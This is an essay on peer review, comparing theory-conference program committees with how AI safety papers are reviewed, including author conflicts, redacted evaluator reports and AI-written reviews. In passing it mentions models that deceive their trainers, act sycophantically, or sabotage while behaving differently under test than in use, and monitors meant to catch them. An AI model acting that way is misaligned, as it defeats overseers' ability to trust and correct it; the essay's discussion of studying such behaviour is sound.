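# Peer review of AI safety papers, and whether the rules of theoretical computer science conferences transfer to it

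## How a program committee works, and where AI safety papers are reviewed

In peer review, researchers check one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Most peer review in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do efficiently, happens through conferences. Each conference has a *program committee*, a group of researchers led by a chair, that reads the submissions and chooses which ones will be presented as talks and published in the proceedings. The two oldest general conferences are the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) and the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS), which held their 58th and 67th meetings in 2026. Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) is younger and favors papers that introduce new concepts.

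AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. A large branch of it, alignment research, studies how to make a system pursue the goals that people intend for it. The field has no conference equivalent to STOC. Some of its papers prove theorems, many more report experiments on language models, and many come from *developers*, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build and sell those models. People who want better review for such papers might look to theoretical computer science, where program committees have developed their practices over half a century. Whether those practices would work for AI safety depends on what they are and on what safety venues have in place of a committee.

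### One submission at STOC

Submissions to STOC 2026 were due on November 4, 2025. STOC's *Call for Papers* set no page limit, but the committee was required to read just the first twelve pages after the title page and could choose whether to read the rest. In those pages, authors had to explain what the paper achieves and why it matters, both to specialists and to theorists in general. They also had to include proofs complete enough for a reader to verify the main claims.

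STOC uses *double-blind review*, in which reviewers are not told the authors' names and authors are not told the reviewers'. Authors therefore leave their names off their submissions, though the chair can see who wrote each paper. STOC's stated aim is only that reviewers reach a first judgment without bias, so authors may post the same paper online under their own names and give talks about it.

Authors submit a list of conflicts with their paper, naming people who should not judge it because, for example, they work at the same university as an author or supervised an author's doctorate. Only the chair and a few members whose help the chair may need can see the list. Authors who declare a false conflict risk rejection, which makes sense because they could otherwise use the list to exclude a hostile expert.

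The chair then divides the submissions among the committee members. The 2026 chair was Artur Czumaj of the University of Warwick, and the published committee has 80 members, including him. Customs vary a little between theory conferences, but members usually start by reading titles and abstracts and marking the submissions they would like to review, which theorists call *bidding*. The chair gives each paper to about three members and keeps it from anyone with a conflict of interest. A member who lacks the time or the exact expertise can ask an outside expert, called a *sub-referee*, to read the paper and write a report. The confidentiality rules of STOC and ITCS both allow this. The member remains responsible for the report when the committee discusses the paper.

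Each reviewer writes a report and scores the paper, often adding a second score for how confident they are. Papers that all three reviewers like, or all three dislike, need little further time, so most of the discussion is about the papers in between. Members hold this discussion in writing on the conference's review software. They read one another's reports, question one another about whether a result is new or a technique is deep, and sometimes ask for a fourth opinion. Members don't take part in discussing papers on which they have a conflict of interest. Because the committee considers the whole batch at once, members can also compare papers with each other and notice if they have scored too harshly. Near the end, the committee is mostly deciding which good papers to leave out.

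STOC promised decisions by February 1, 2026, 89 days after the deadline, a period that included the winter holidays. FOCS's *Call For Papers* (2026) allowed 93 days, from April 1 to July 3, while ITCS allowed 63 days for its January 2027 meeting. STOC authors had until March 31 to submit final versions, and the conference opened in Salt Lake City on June 22. According to STOC's *General Information*, the organizers added a sixth day, June 27, for a workshop on whether AI can do theory.

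STOC accepted 212 papers, but its list of them omits the number of submissions needed to calculate an acceptance rate. At three reviews each, the accepted papers alone come to 636 reviews, or about eight per committee member, and the committee also had to judge the rejected papers. The load is heavy even at a more specialized meeting. The Symposium on Computational Geometry received 332 abstracts and then 272 full papers for 2026, and its chairs, Ahn, Hoffmann and Nayyeri (2026), wrote in *SoCG 2026 PC Report* that it was "not feasible" to look at all of them in detail.

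Committee members may submit papers, and many do. Valentine Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova both sat on the 2026 committee and together wrote an accepted paper on Kolmogorov complexity. Jason Li, also a member, is the sole author of one on shortest paths. This is reasonable, because the committee includes a fair number of the field's most active researchers, and a ban would deprive the conference of either their papers or their service. Theory committees therefore routinely judge their own members' work, and they rely on recusal to make that tolerable. The chair may not submit, because the chair can see every author's name and every declared conflict. FOCS also bars the co-chair from submitting. At STOC, only members who haven't submitted papers make the final choice of best papers. ITCS promises that members' papers will get no advantage and that members won't be able to see the reviews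 of their own papers.

### Why computer science publishes at conferences

Computer scientists mostly publish their finished work at conferences, whereas in most sciences a conference talk reports work in progress and the journal article is the publication. A STOC paper counts in hiring and promotion much as a good journal article does in other fields. STOC will not consider work that has already appeared in a journal or another conference's proceedings, except for results published in *Science* or *Nature*.

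Speed is the usual reason given for reviewing papers at conferences instead of journals. TheoretiCS, a careful and well-regarded theory journal, received 61 submissions in 2025 (TheoretiCS, 2026). By the end of the year it had accepted 3 of them, and 29 were still waiting for a decision, as were 6 from the year before. It usually sends rejections within three months, which is about how long STOC takes to decide on all its submissions. A conference can do this because it has to announce decisions before a fixed meeting date. The submission deadline also pushes authors to finish their papers, and the meeting itself is useful because it brings the field together for a week.

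One machine learning conference has just given up the single annual batch because of its drawbacks. On October 29, 2026, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of the Reinforcement Learning Conference, began taking submissions all year round. Authors whose papers it accepts by a set date will present them at the next conference. The editors objected that the old system assigned all reviewers at once, so reviewers were chosen for availability and not necessarily for expertise. They also objected that all decisions had to go out together, even when a review was missing or a paper needed more discussion, and that each year's new chairs changed the process slightly.

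STOC also has annual chairs and a similar calendar. Sub-refereeing reduces the first problem at theory conferences, because a committee member who is assigned a paper outside their competence can then find a suitable reader from anywhere in the field. This only works if members know who that reader is and can get them to agree within a few weeks.

### Where safety papers go

In theoretical computer science, a program committee is a named group that takes one batch of papers, discusses them together and decides under a chair which to accept. Few AI safety papers go through such a committee.

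The largest share of formally reviewed safety work probably goes to the main tracks of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three biggest machine learning conferences, where it competes with papers on everything else. For a sense of scale, ICML (2026) reports that an AI tool from Google gave authors comments on about 4,500 papers before that year's deadline. (STOC had tried AI feedback first, and reviewers did not see it at either conference.) At three reviews each, 4,500 papers would need 13,500 reviews, or nearly 170 from every member of a committee the size of STOC's.

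The machine learning conferences therefore recruit thousands of reviewers and organize them in a hierarchy, with area chairs above the reviewers and program chairs at the top. A reviewer reads a handful of papers. An area chair guides the discussion of a somewhat larger set and recommends a decision on each. Some of these conferences call their reviewers a program committee, but no group discusses all the submissions together, and the reviewers of one safety paper may have no contact with the reviewers of another.

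The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research, describe the reviewing pool at these conferences as restricted, rushed and weakly motivated, and think the conferences favor short-term capabilities over conceptual understanding. They were making the case for a rival venue, which is a reason to discount their criticism somewhat. But the Reinforcement Learning Journal's complaint about reviewers' availability and expertise is similar, and it comes from people who had run a conference on the annual model themselves.

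Workshops, mostly one-day meetings alongside a big conference, take a lot of safety work at an earlier stage. The organizers recruit reviewers for a small batch of papers, as a theory committee might on a larger scale, but the review is usually light. Most workshops publish no formal proceedings, so authors can submit the same paper to a conference afterward. A wrong decision does little harm, and nobody outside the field treats acceptance as proof of much.

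Several specialist conferences come closer to theory's model, with an annual deadline and a committee that knows the subject. Each covers only a part of AI safety:

- SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, deals with attacks, defenses and privacy.
- FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, is about the effects of automated systems on people and institutions.
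- AIES, run by the ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), covers ethics and society.
- IASEAI, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, held its first conference in 2025 and mixes technical work with policy.

The AAAI has also opened an alignment track within its very large conference, which gives alignment papers their own reviewers under the same kind of hierarchy as at ICML. The Technical AI Safety Conference, which met in Oxford on May 14, 2026, is at the informal end of the range. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *Open calls for papers* lists its call as closing on May 1. That left thirteen days before the conference, which is enough time to choose speakers but hardly enough to check their results.

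Two newer venues focus on the mathematical and conceptual side of alignment, which the machine learning conferences serve badly. One is ILIAD, a conference first held in Berkeley in 2024 with about 120 people. It released the first issue of its proceedings, nine workshop papers, more than eight months after the meeting (ILIAD 2025). The organizers called the delay "silly" and admitted that they had lacked experience with reviewing. They had made submitters review each other's papers, assigned at random. For the second issue, for the 2025 conference, they planned for about 25 submissions and offered reviewers around $200 for a useful report and double that for an excellent one.

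They also planned to publish each accepted paper with a *reviewer abstract*, a short public assessment by one of its reviewers. ILIAD's proceedings are non-archival, so authors can publish the same paper elsewhere. An editor picks the reviewers and makes the decision, and with so few papers there is hardly a batch to compare.

The Alignment Journal came out of the same circle. It first invited selected authors to submit, and on October 22, 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could. The journal's homepage then showed no published papers and four under review, which had three of the nine reviewers they needed. It is far too early to say how well the process works, or whether the pay (the plan was roughly $500 to $2,000 per review) will attract the missing reviewers.

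Under the Alignment Journal's stated process, one of eight senior editors takes charge of a submission and usually recruits an *action editor*, who finds the reviewers and leads the discussion. Reviewers know who the authors are but stay anonymous to them during review, though by default the journal names the reviewers once it accepts the paper. Until the journal adopts a formal system of governance, its senior editors are to decide acceptances by consensus of the full board, which makes it closer to a theory committee than ICML is in this one respect. Unlike a theory committee, the journal considers each paper separately. The paper has to meet a standard of correctness, insight and value to other researchers, and the editors have no batch of competing papers to help them work out what that standard means in practice.

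The journal also declines some kinds of papers without review, including benchmarks and datasets, evaluations of a model's capabilities or tendencies that offer no conceptual advance, and interpretability results (findings about a model's internal workings) that make no formal claim. It welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced models. Still, the journal is the venue most like a theory conference, and it is designed for papers that resemble theory papers, so developers will have to submit much of what they write elsewhere.

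A lot of AI safety research goes straight onto the web. The AI Alignment Forum, a moderated site for technical posts, opened under that name on October 29, 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. An earlier version of the entry (Pablo, 2022) quotes the forum's founders, who wrote that two decades before they might have built a conference or a journal, but that an online forum promised "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They were right that it would be faster, but whether it is more comprehensive is more doubtful. The Alignment Journal's founders, who know the forum well, say that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, but that all except the most popular work often lacks deep expert review.

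Developers also publish safety papers in their own outlets, such as Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the blog to publish *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which has all the parts of a conference paper. They built AI agents that devise training methods to make a model less deceptive, less sycophantic or harder to trick into harmful answers. Across ten such failures, the agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Readers could use the result the day it was posted, but they had no outside committee's assessment of it.

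### Reviewer conflicts and author conflicts

The same study helps separate two meanings of "conflict of interest". Suppose Chen and colleagues submitted it to a conference, and it was assigned to a reviewer who used to work with one of them. That is a *reviewer conflict*, a tie between reviewer and author that could sway the review. The chair resolves it through recusal, by giving the paper to someone else.

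Now suppose that no reviewer knows any of the three authors. The authors did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, and their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model that Anthropic sells. A finding that such agents beat experienced researchers is good news for the company. This is an *author conflict*, a stake that the authors or their employer have in the result. The study may still be entirely sound. But changing the reviewers doesn't remove the conflict, because the stake is the authors' or their employer's. The usual remedy is disclosure, so that reviewers and readers know where to check more carefully.

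The conflict rules in the calls for STOC, FOCS and ITCS are about reviewers. Authors list the people who should not review their paper, but the form doesn't require them to say what they stand to gain if the theorem is true. For double-blind review, FOCS also tells authors to leave out their affiliations and the acknowledgments section, where they would normally thank their funders. A FOCS reviewer who follows the spirit of the rules therefore forms a first opinion without knowing who funded the work or who employs the authors.

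The Alignment Journal, by contrast, requires every submission to be already public as a preprint that names its authors. Its reviewers can see an author's employer from the start, but also whether the author is famous or a friend. A venue that wants to reveal conflicts of interest and also prevent favoritism has to decide who learns what about the authors, and when. Recusal alone would do little for the developer's paper, because even if every employee of the company recused themselves, the numbers in the paper would still come from the company.

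## What a reviewer can check: a proof, or an experiment on a private model

Theory conferences don't ask authors what they stand to gain from a result. They don't need to, because a reviewer can check a proof step by step even if its author will get a job, a prize and the winnings of a bet if the theorem is true. STOC requires complete proofs, so reviewers have the evidence as soon as a paper is submitted. It also expects authors to post the full version of an accepted paper, including proofs, on a public preprint server by the time they hand in the final copy, so anyone who distrusts the committee can check the proofs themselves.

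A reviewer of an experiment on a language model gets only a description of the evidence. If a paper reports that a model lied in 30 percent of trials, the reviewer has to run the model to confirm the number. When only the developer has the model, the reviewer can't do this, and the developer's stake in the result matters a great deal.

### Wrong proofs at good conferences

Reviewers can check a proof they have in front of them, but they don't always do it. At STOC they only have to read the first twelve pages of a submission, and a hard proof can be much longer.

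László Babai's *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time*, which appeared at STOC in 2016, is more than eighty pages long in its full version. It presents an algorithm that decides whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Babai argued that for networks with n nodes, the algorithm needs at most about exp((log n)^c) steps, where c is a constant, far fewer than any earlier algorithm needed. While preparing a seminar lecture on the proof, the mathematician Harald Helfgott found a mistake in how Babai had counted the steps. Babai withdrew the claim on January 4, 2017. The algorithm was still faster than its predecessors, but not as fast as he had claimed. Within a week he had repaired it and restored the original bound.

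Another mistake took longer to find. In 2020 Thomas Vidick announced an error in a central argument of his FOCS 2013 paper on games between players who share quantum entanglement. Researchers had been building on the argument for years. Vidick and four co-authors had used it in the first version of a well-known proof about what a verifier can learn from powerful but untrustworthy provers, and they had to replace it with a different test.

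Nobody needed special access to find either mistake; Helfgott worked from the paper. But both results were famous, and an error in a paper that nobody lectures on or extends could go unnoticed for decades. Acceptance at a theory conference means that a few competent people read at least part of the paper and believed it, which is tolerable because everyone else can keep checking.

### Reviews written by machines

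The organizers of STOC 2026 tried to catch such errors before the committee saw them. According to STOC's *Experimental Program*, authors could send in their full paper by November 1, three days before the submission deadline, and get comments from a tool built on Google's Gemini model and tuned for mathematical rigor. The organizers aimed to reply within 48 hours, and authors could revise and try again. Of the four people who ran the experiment, two sat on the program committee and three had Google addresses.

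They promised not to store the papers, train a model on them, or show the comments to the committee. They asked authors to talk to them before sharing a review publicly. They also warned that the tool could flag a correct step as a gap because it lacked knowledge of "folklore" results, facts that specialists take for granted but that may never have been written up.

Google reported in December 2025 that authors had opted in more than 80 percent of the papers submitted by the end of the trial. Of those who answered its survey, 97 percent found the comments helpful. One author wrote that the tool had found a simple bug that invalidated the whole proof and that the authors had missed for months. The survey can't show how many errors the tool missed, because an author who got a clean report on a wrong proof would have been pleased too.

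The AAAI went further at its 2026 conference and showed AI reviews to the human reviewers. The Alignment Journal summarizes the results in a survey of AI review tools. Each of the 22,977 submissions that reached full review got one clearly labeled AI review, with no score or recommendation. In the organizers' own survey, which drew 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality. The AI's lead was largest in detecting technical errors, raising points that nobody had considered, and suggesting improvements to the presentation.

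The reviewers were more divided about what the AI added. In the survey, 46.6 percent said it had caught problems humans would struggle to catch, and 49.4 percent said it had missed things humans would catch. Only 13.8 percent said it had changed their evaluation. The AI judged novelty and significance poorly, raised trivial objections, wrote too much and sometimes misread the paper. Still, the reviews were ready within a day and cost less than a dollar each, or under $23,000 for the entire conference, which is cheap enough that a conference could put up with many trivial objections.

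A model that is good at finding technical errors can do most of the tedious work of reviewing a theory paper, but it helps less with an experiment. The editors of *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on reports of clinical trials. According to the Alignment Journal's survey, the models flagged implausible justifications of sample size and incomplete descriptions of how doctors had randomly assigned patients. These are faults in the write-up, but neither model could have detected it if the investigators had left out forty patients without saying so.

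### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI provided an extreme example of a checkable result from an author with a stake in it. On October 26, 2026, it announced that its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. Part of the material was in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as shepherds, organizing groups to understand them.

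A company that sells AI stands to gain from settling a famous problem. The physicist David Gross chaired the five experts who reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. They could ignore the company's interest when judging whether the formal proof was valid, because a computer can check that. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". As of their November 3 statement, they were still comparing the definitions in the Lean files with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

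OpenAI had offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim, but the committee found the theorem "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

They also had a dispute with other researchers, who objected that the committee was withholding the files while it read them. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee announced a first release on November 9, with part of the material still missing. On November 25 the committee released everything it still held and marked each item as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, but they concluded that the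 group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and that physicists should first discuss the matter openly.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" and forget that Lean counts 0 as one of them. The statement would then be false, because a = b = c = 0 is a solution. This mistake does no lasting damage, because Lean will reject every attempt to prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse, because the proof will pass.

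A reader has to look for such slips by hand, which can mean a lot of reading. According to Xena, the definitions that matter in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups take up around 5,600 lines, written by AI. The post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

The theorem proved in Lean may also differ from the one stated in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and according to the same post, 290 theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the code proves one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every main theorem, but a hurried reviewer who saw the word "Lean" might easily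 assume it did. Three of the papers that came without Lean code have had to be retracted because of a sign error.

Researchers still have to understand a proof even when it is correct and proves the right theorem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen responded to an OpenAI proof on a problem he had partly solved in 2016. He presumed the proof was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it.

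A theory committee could verify a proof that a monitoring system will catch a sabotaging model if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. But finding out whether any real model meets that condition requires experiments, and a reviewer would need access to the model to check them.

### A report whose evidence stayed with the developer

On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a report on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The report shows how little of an important claim an outsider may be able to test. The speedup matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to find out what is wrong with each one.

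METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

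Suppose METR had sent the report to a conference. A reviewer with no access to Anthropic would have been in roughly this position:

| METR's claim | What the reviewer could test |
|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). | The statistics, given the scores. The scores themselves, only for models that outsiders can run. |
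| With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. | A good part of it, since many developers sell access to their models. |
| On well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. | Whether this follows from the evidence that METR could publish. |
| AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. | Very little. METR calls this a guess, and the interviews and internal data are private. |

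The benchmark figure is the most testable of these, and the one that access to the data would most help to check. METR tried other reasonable analyses and got figures from 1.1, which is hardly a change, to 2.9. A skeptical reviewer would want to try a few more. METR also suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A reviewer could think of a third explanation but would struggle to rule any of them out.

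The larger difficulty is that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and used that right freely. METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk without restriction, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

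Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research would help its rivals, some of which may be less careful. But if a theorist cut the most important lemmas from a STOC submission because competitors might use them, the paper would be rejected, however good the reason. METR was open about what was missing, unlike most papers with private data, but its readers still have to take its word.

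Some papers from developers are less closed. Chen and colleagues built their automated researchers at Anthropic using Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone can pay to run, so an outsider could repeat some of that study. Repeating the comparison with 28 experienced human researchers would take longer and cost more, and a reviewer with three weeks and no budget won't do it.

### Substitutes for the missing evidence

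The simplest remedy is for authors to release their code and data, so that reviewers can look for mistakes in the analysis and other groups can repeat the experiment on a different model. But replication is less conclusive when the original model is private. If a second group runs the same code on a public model and doesn't find the same effect, the first result may have been wrong, or the two models may differ. Theorists don't face this ambiguity, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who checks it.

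The Alignment Journal handles the problem partly through its choice of papers. Its editors ask for a claim whose significance would survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Authors can submit a theorem, an impossibility proof, a protocol with worked-out guarantees, or a conceptual argument that is "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome to confirm or probe such a claim. The editors also want more negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the authors can explain.

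METR's report would fail this test, because without Anthropic's models there would be nothing to estimate. Most work on whether a particular system is safe to release would also fail. A journal of general science can reasonably exclude such papers, but somebody has to review them, and people will act on them sooner than on other papers.

The rule also concerns why a claim matters, which is a little different from whether anyone can check it. A paper on how models learn to deceive their trainers might matter for every future system and still rest on the logs of a single private one. The journal will probably get papers like that, since it invites rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models. Under its other criteria, claims must be "worthy of belief", results that are hard to reproduce deserve less confidence, and serious caveats belong somewhere as prominent as the abstract.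 If the authors haven't shared the code, data or other materials a reader would need, the reviewer abstract should include a warning. Adding one takes almost no effort, and any safety venue could adopt the practice for its next issue.

None of this brings a reviewer closer to the private evidence. The alternative is to give some outsiders access to it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants them to have expertise and to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company. It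 also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

Anthropic gave six METR employees a place to work, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it can't veto what they publish. METR is also allowed to tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Without that disclosure, a reader couldn't tell whether an argument was weak or had lost its support to redaction.

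OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information. It can only request a delay, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse, and a finding that appears after a model's release is less useful to people deciding whether to rely on the model.

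A reviewer with inside access has already found something that outside reviewers would have missed. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a public report on the risks of its models that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but it would have given readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to a factor of 2.

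In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A conference reviewer could not have reached that view from the public text. For an earlier review, described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators saw five passages that the public version left out and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

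Some people nevertheless think that embedded evaluators are a poor check. SE Gyges (2026) answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the October announcement in response to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

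The point about authority seems right to me as a description of the arrangement: Anthropic invited METR and could stop.

METR's public disagreement with the August report is only weak evidence against the rest of the criticism, because the two sides agreed on the main question of risk.

Staff time is a harder limit. A single report took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. No program committee could put that much time into each submission, and few researchers could leave their jobs to do it. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

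Gross's committee held the Yang–Mills files for a few weeks and then published them, so that anyone could find what the committee had missed. Anthropic's redactions, however, have no end date, and the company under evaluation decides what to redact. If a conference received a paper like METR's, its reviewers could still check the statistics, ask the evaluators which conclusions would change without the hidden evidence, and print the answer next to the paper.

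## Making reviewers' scores comparable

Reviewers use scoring scales differently. A 6 out of 10 can mean praise from one reviewer and rejection from another. If a venue averages these scores and accepts papers above a cutoff, some papers get in because they were assigned generous reviewers. This problem is called *miscalibration*, and *calibration* means making the scores comparable, either by discussion or by statistics.

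Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, split the score that reviewer j gives paper i into three parts:

> score(i, j) = quality(i) + offset(j) + noise(i, j)

Quality is the part of the score that all reviewers share. The offset is how generous reviewer j is with every paper. The noise is how far this reviewer's opinion of this paper departs from the others', which can reflect disagreement between careful experts as well as carelessness. Some models also multiply quality by a scale factor for each reviewer, because one reviewer may use scores from 2 to 9 while another stays between 5 and 7.

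Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired NeurIPS in 2014, fitted the three-part model to about 6,000 scores from 1,474 reviewers. The variance, a measure of spread, was 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for offsets and 1.27 for noise, so offsets made up only about 9 percent of the total. Adjusting for offsets can help with the harsh reviewers authors complain about, but at that conference disagreement over particular papers contributed about five times as much variance.

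### How theory committees compare papers

Theory committees depend on each member reading a lot of papers. FOCS received 280 submissions in 2013, and Omer Reingold, who chaired the committee, assigned each one to three members. Each member had fewer than 40 papers, which Reingold called "very reasonable" in *On the Importance and Risks in Using Sub-Reviewers* (2013). The next year FOCS had a little over 270 submissions and 22 members besides the chair, or about 37 papers per member if each paper had three readers. Someone who has read 37 papers can rank them without worrying much about what a score of 6 means.

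The chair of FOCS 2014 did not try to adjust reviewers' scores. *Tips for future FOCS/STOC program chairs* (2015), the chair's account of the job, says this was because every grade had a stated meaning that had to match the text of the review. If the two didn't match, the chair asked the reviewer to explain and sometimes got another review.

Goldreich's *Suggestions to program committees* proposes a scale for STOC and FOCS in which each score commits the reviewer to doing something, so colleagues can find out whether the reviewer meant it. A 7 means the paper is among the best 25 to 35 and the reviewer will argue for it. A 6 means the reviewer leans toward acceptance but leaving the paper out "would be no great loss". A reviewer who gives a 10 promises to resign if the committee rejects the paper. Goldreich also allows fractions such as 5.5, because rounding loses information. The scores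 only produce a first ranking, which helps the committee see which papers it needs to discuss.

At FOCS 2014, committee members had five weeks between the review deadline and their meeting, and they wrote an average of 11.3 comments per paper. The chair wanted them to settle all questions of fact in that time, such as whether a proof was correct or whether someone else had the result first. Scores could remain far apart if the gap reflected a difference of opinion. Papers that excited none of their reviewers went onto a list of proposed rejections, and any committee member could take a paper off it. About 20 papers were clear favorites and needed little further discussion. The remaining papers went to a two-day meeting with about 14 hours for discussion, enough for at most 140 papers at six minutes each.

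The average score decided very little under this system. Someone had to make the case for each accepted paper to more than twenty colleagues, who had their own favorites and knew that places were limited. This requires a committee small enough to meet in one room. STOC 2026 has already given up part of this system, since its 80 committee members discuss papers in writing.

A safety workshop usually has much less data for making reviewers' scores comparable. Each reviewer for the first ILIAD proceedings had two papers and so could make only one comparison.

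### Correcting the scores by formula

If reviewers can't compare enough papers themselves, the venue can try to correct their scores afterward. The crudest method is to standardize the scores by subtracting each reviewer's average and dividing by the spread of that reviewer's scores. This is reasonable for a reviewer who has read forty papers, but if a reviewer has read only two, scores of 6 and 7 become −1 and +1, and so do scores of 2 and 9.

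John Platt, who chaired NeurIPS in 2006, used a form of least squares to find the paper qualities and reviewer offsets that together come closest to the actual scores. The method penalizes large offsets so that a reviewer isn't treated as harsh because of one low score. Zoubin Ghahramani and Max Welling used a Bayesian version in 2013, and Cortes and Lawrence used another in 2014. A Bayesian correction starts from an assumption about how much reviewers' offsets vary and updates it with each reviewer's scores. For all these methods, the most useful data comes from reviewers who have scored the same papers.

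To see how much such a correction can achieve, suppose that quality, offset and noise each follow a bell curve with variance 1, and that the venue assigns papers at random and knows nothing else. Suppose also that the average score across the venue is set to zero. Each score from a reviewer is then the reviewer's offset plus the paper's unknown quality and some noise. Quality and noise together have variance 2, so the average of k scores from the same reviewer estimates the offset with an error of variance 2/k.

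Bayesian updating adds up precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. The starting assumption contributes 1 and the scores contribute k/2, so the variance that remains in the offset is

> 1 / (1 + k/2)

The best estimate of the offset is the reviewer's average multiplied by k/(k + 2), which gives the last column below.

| Papers the reviewer read | Variance left in the offset | Share of the apparent harshness to correct |
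|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 0.29 | 71 percent |
| 10 | 0.17 | 83 percent |
| 20 | 0.09 | 91 percent |
| 40 | 0.05 | 95 percent |

The formula removes nearly all the uncertainty about the offset for a theory committee member with forty papers, who can also most easily do without the correction. Half the uncertainty remains for a workshop reviewer with two papers, because two low scores may only mean that the papers were weak.

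Other reviewers' scores on the same papers would help, but only up to a point. Even if the venue knew every paper's quality exactly, the remaining variance would be 1/(1 + k), or a third for someone who read two papers. The gain is also small when offsets are small to begin with. NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 scored about four papers each, and with that year's variances the same method would reduce the offset's variance from 0.24 to 0.17, in scores whose total variance was 2.79.

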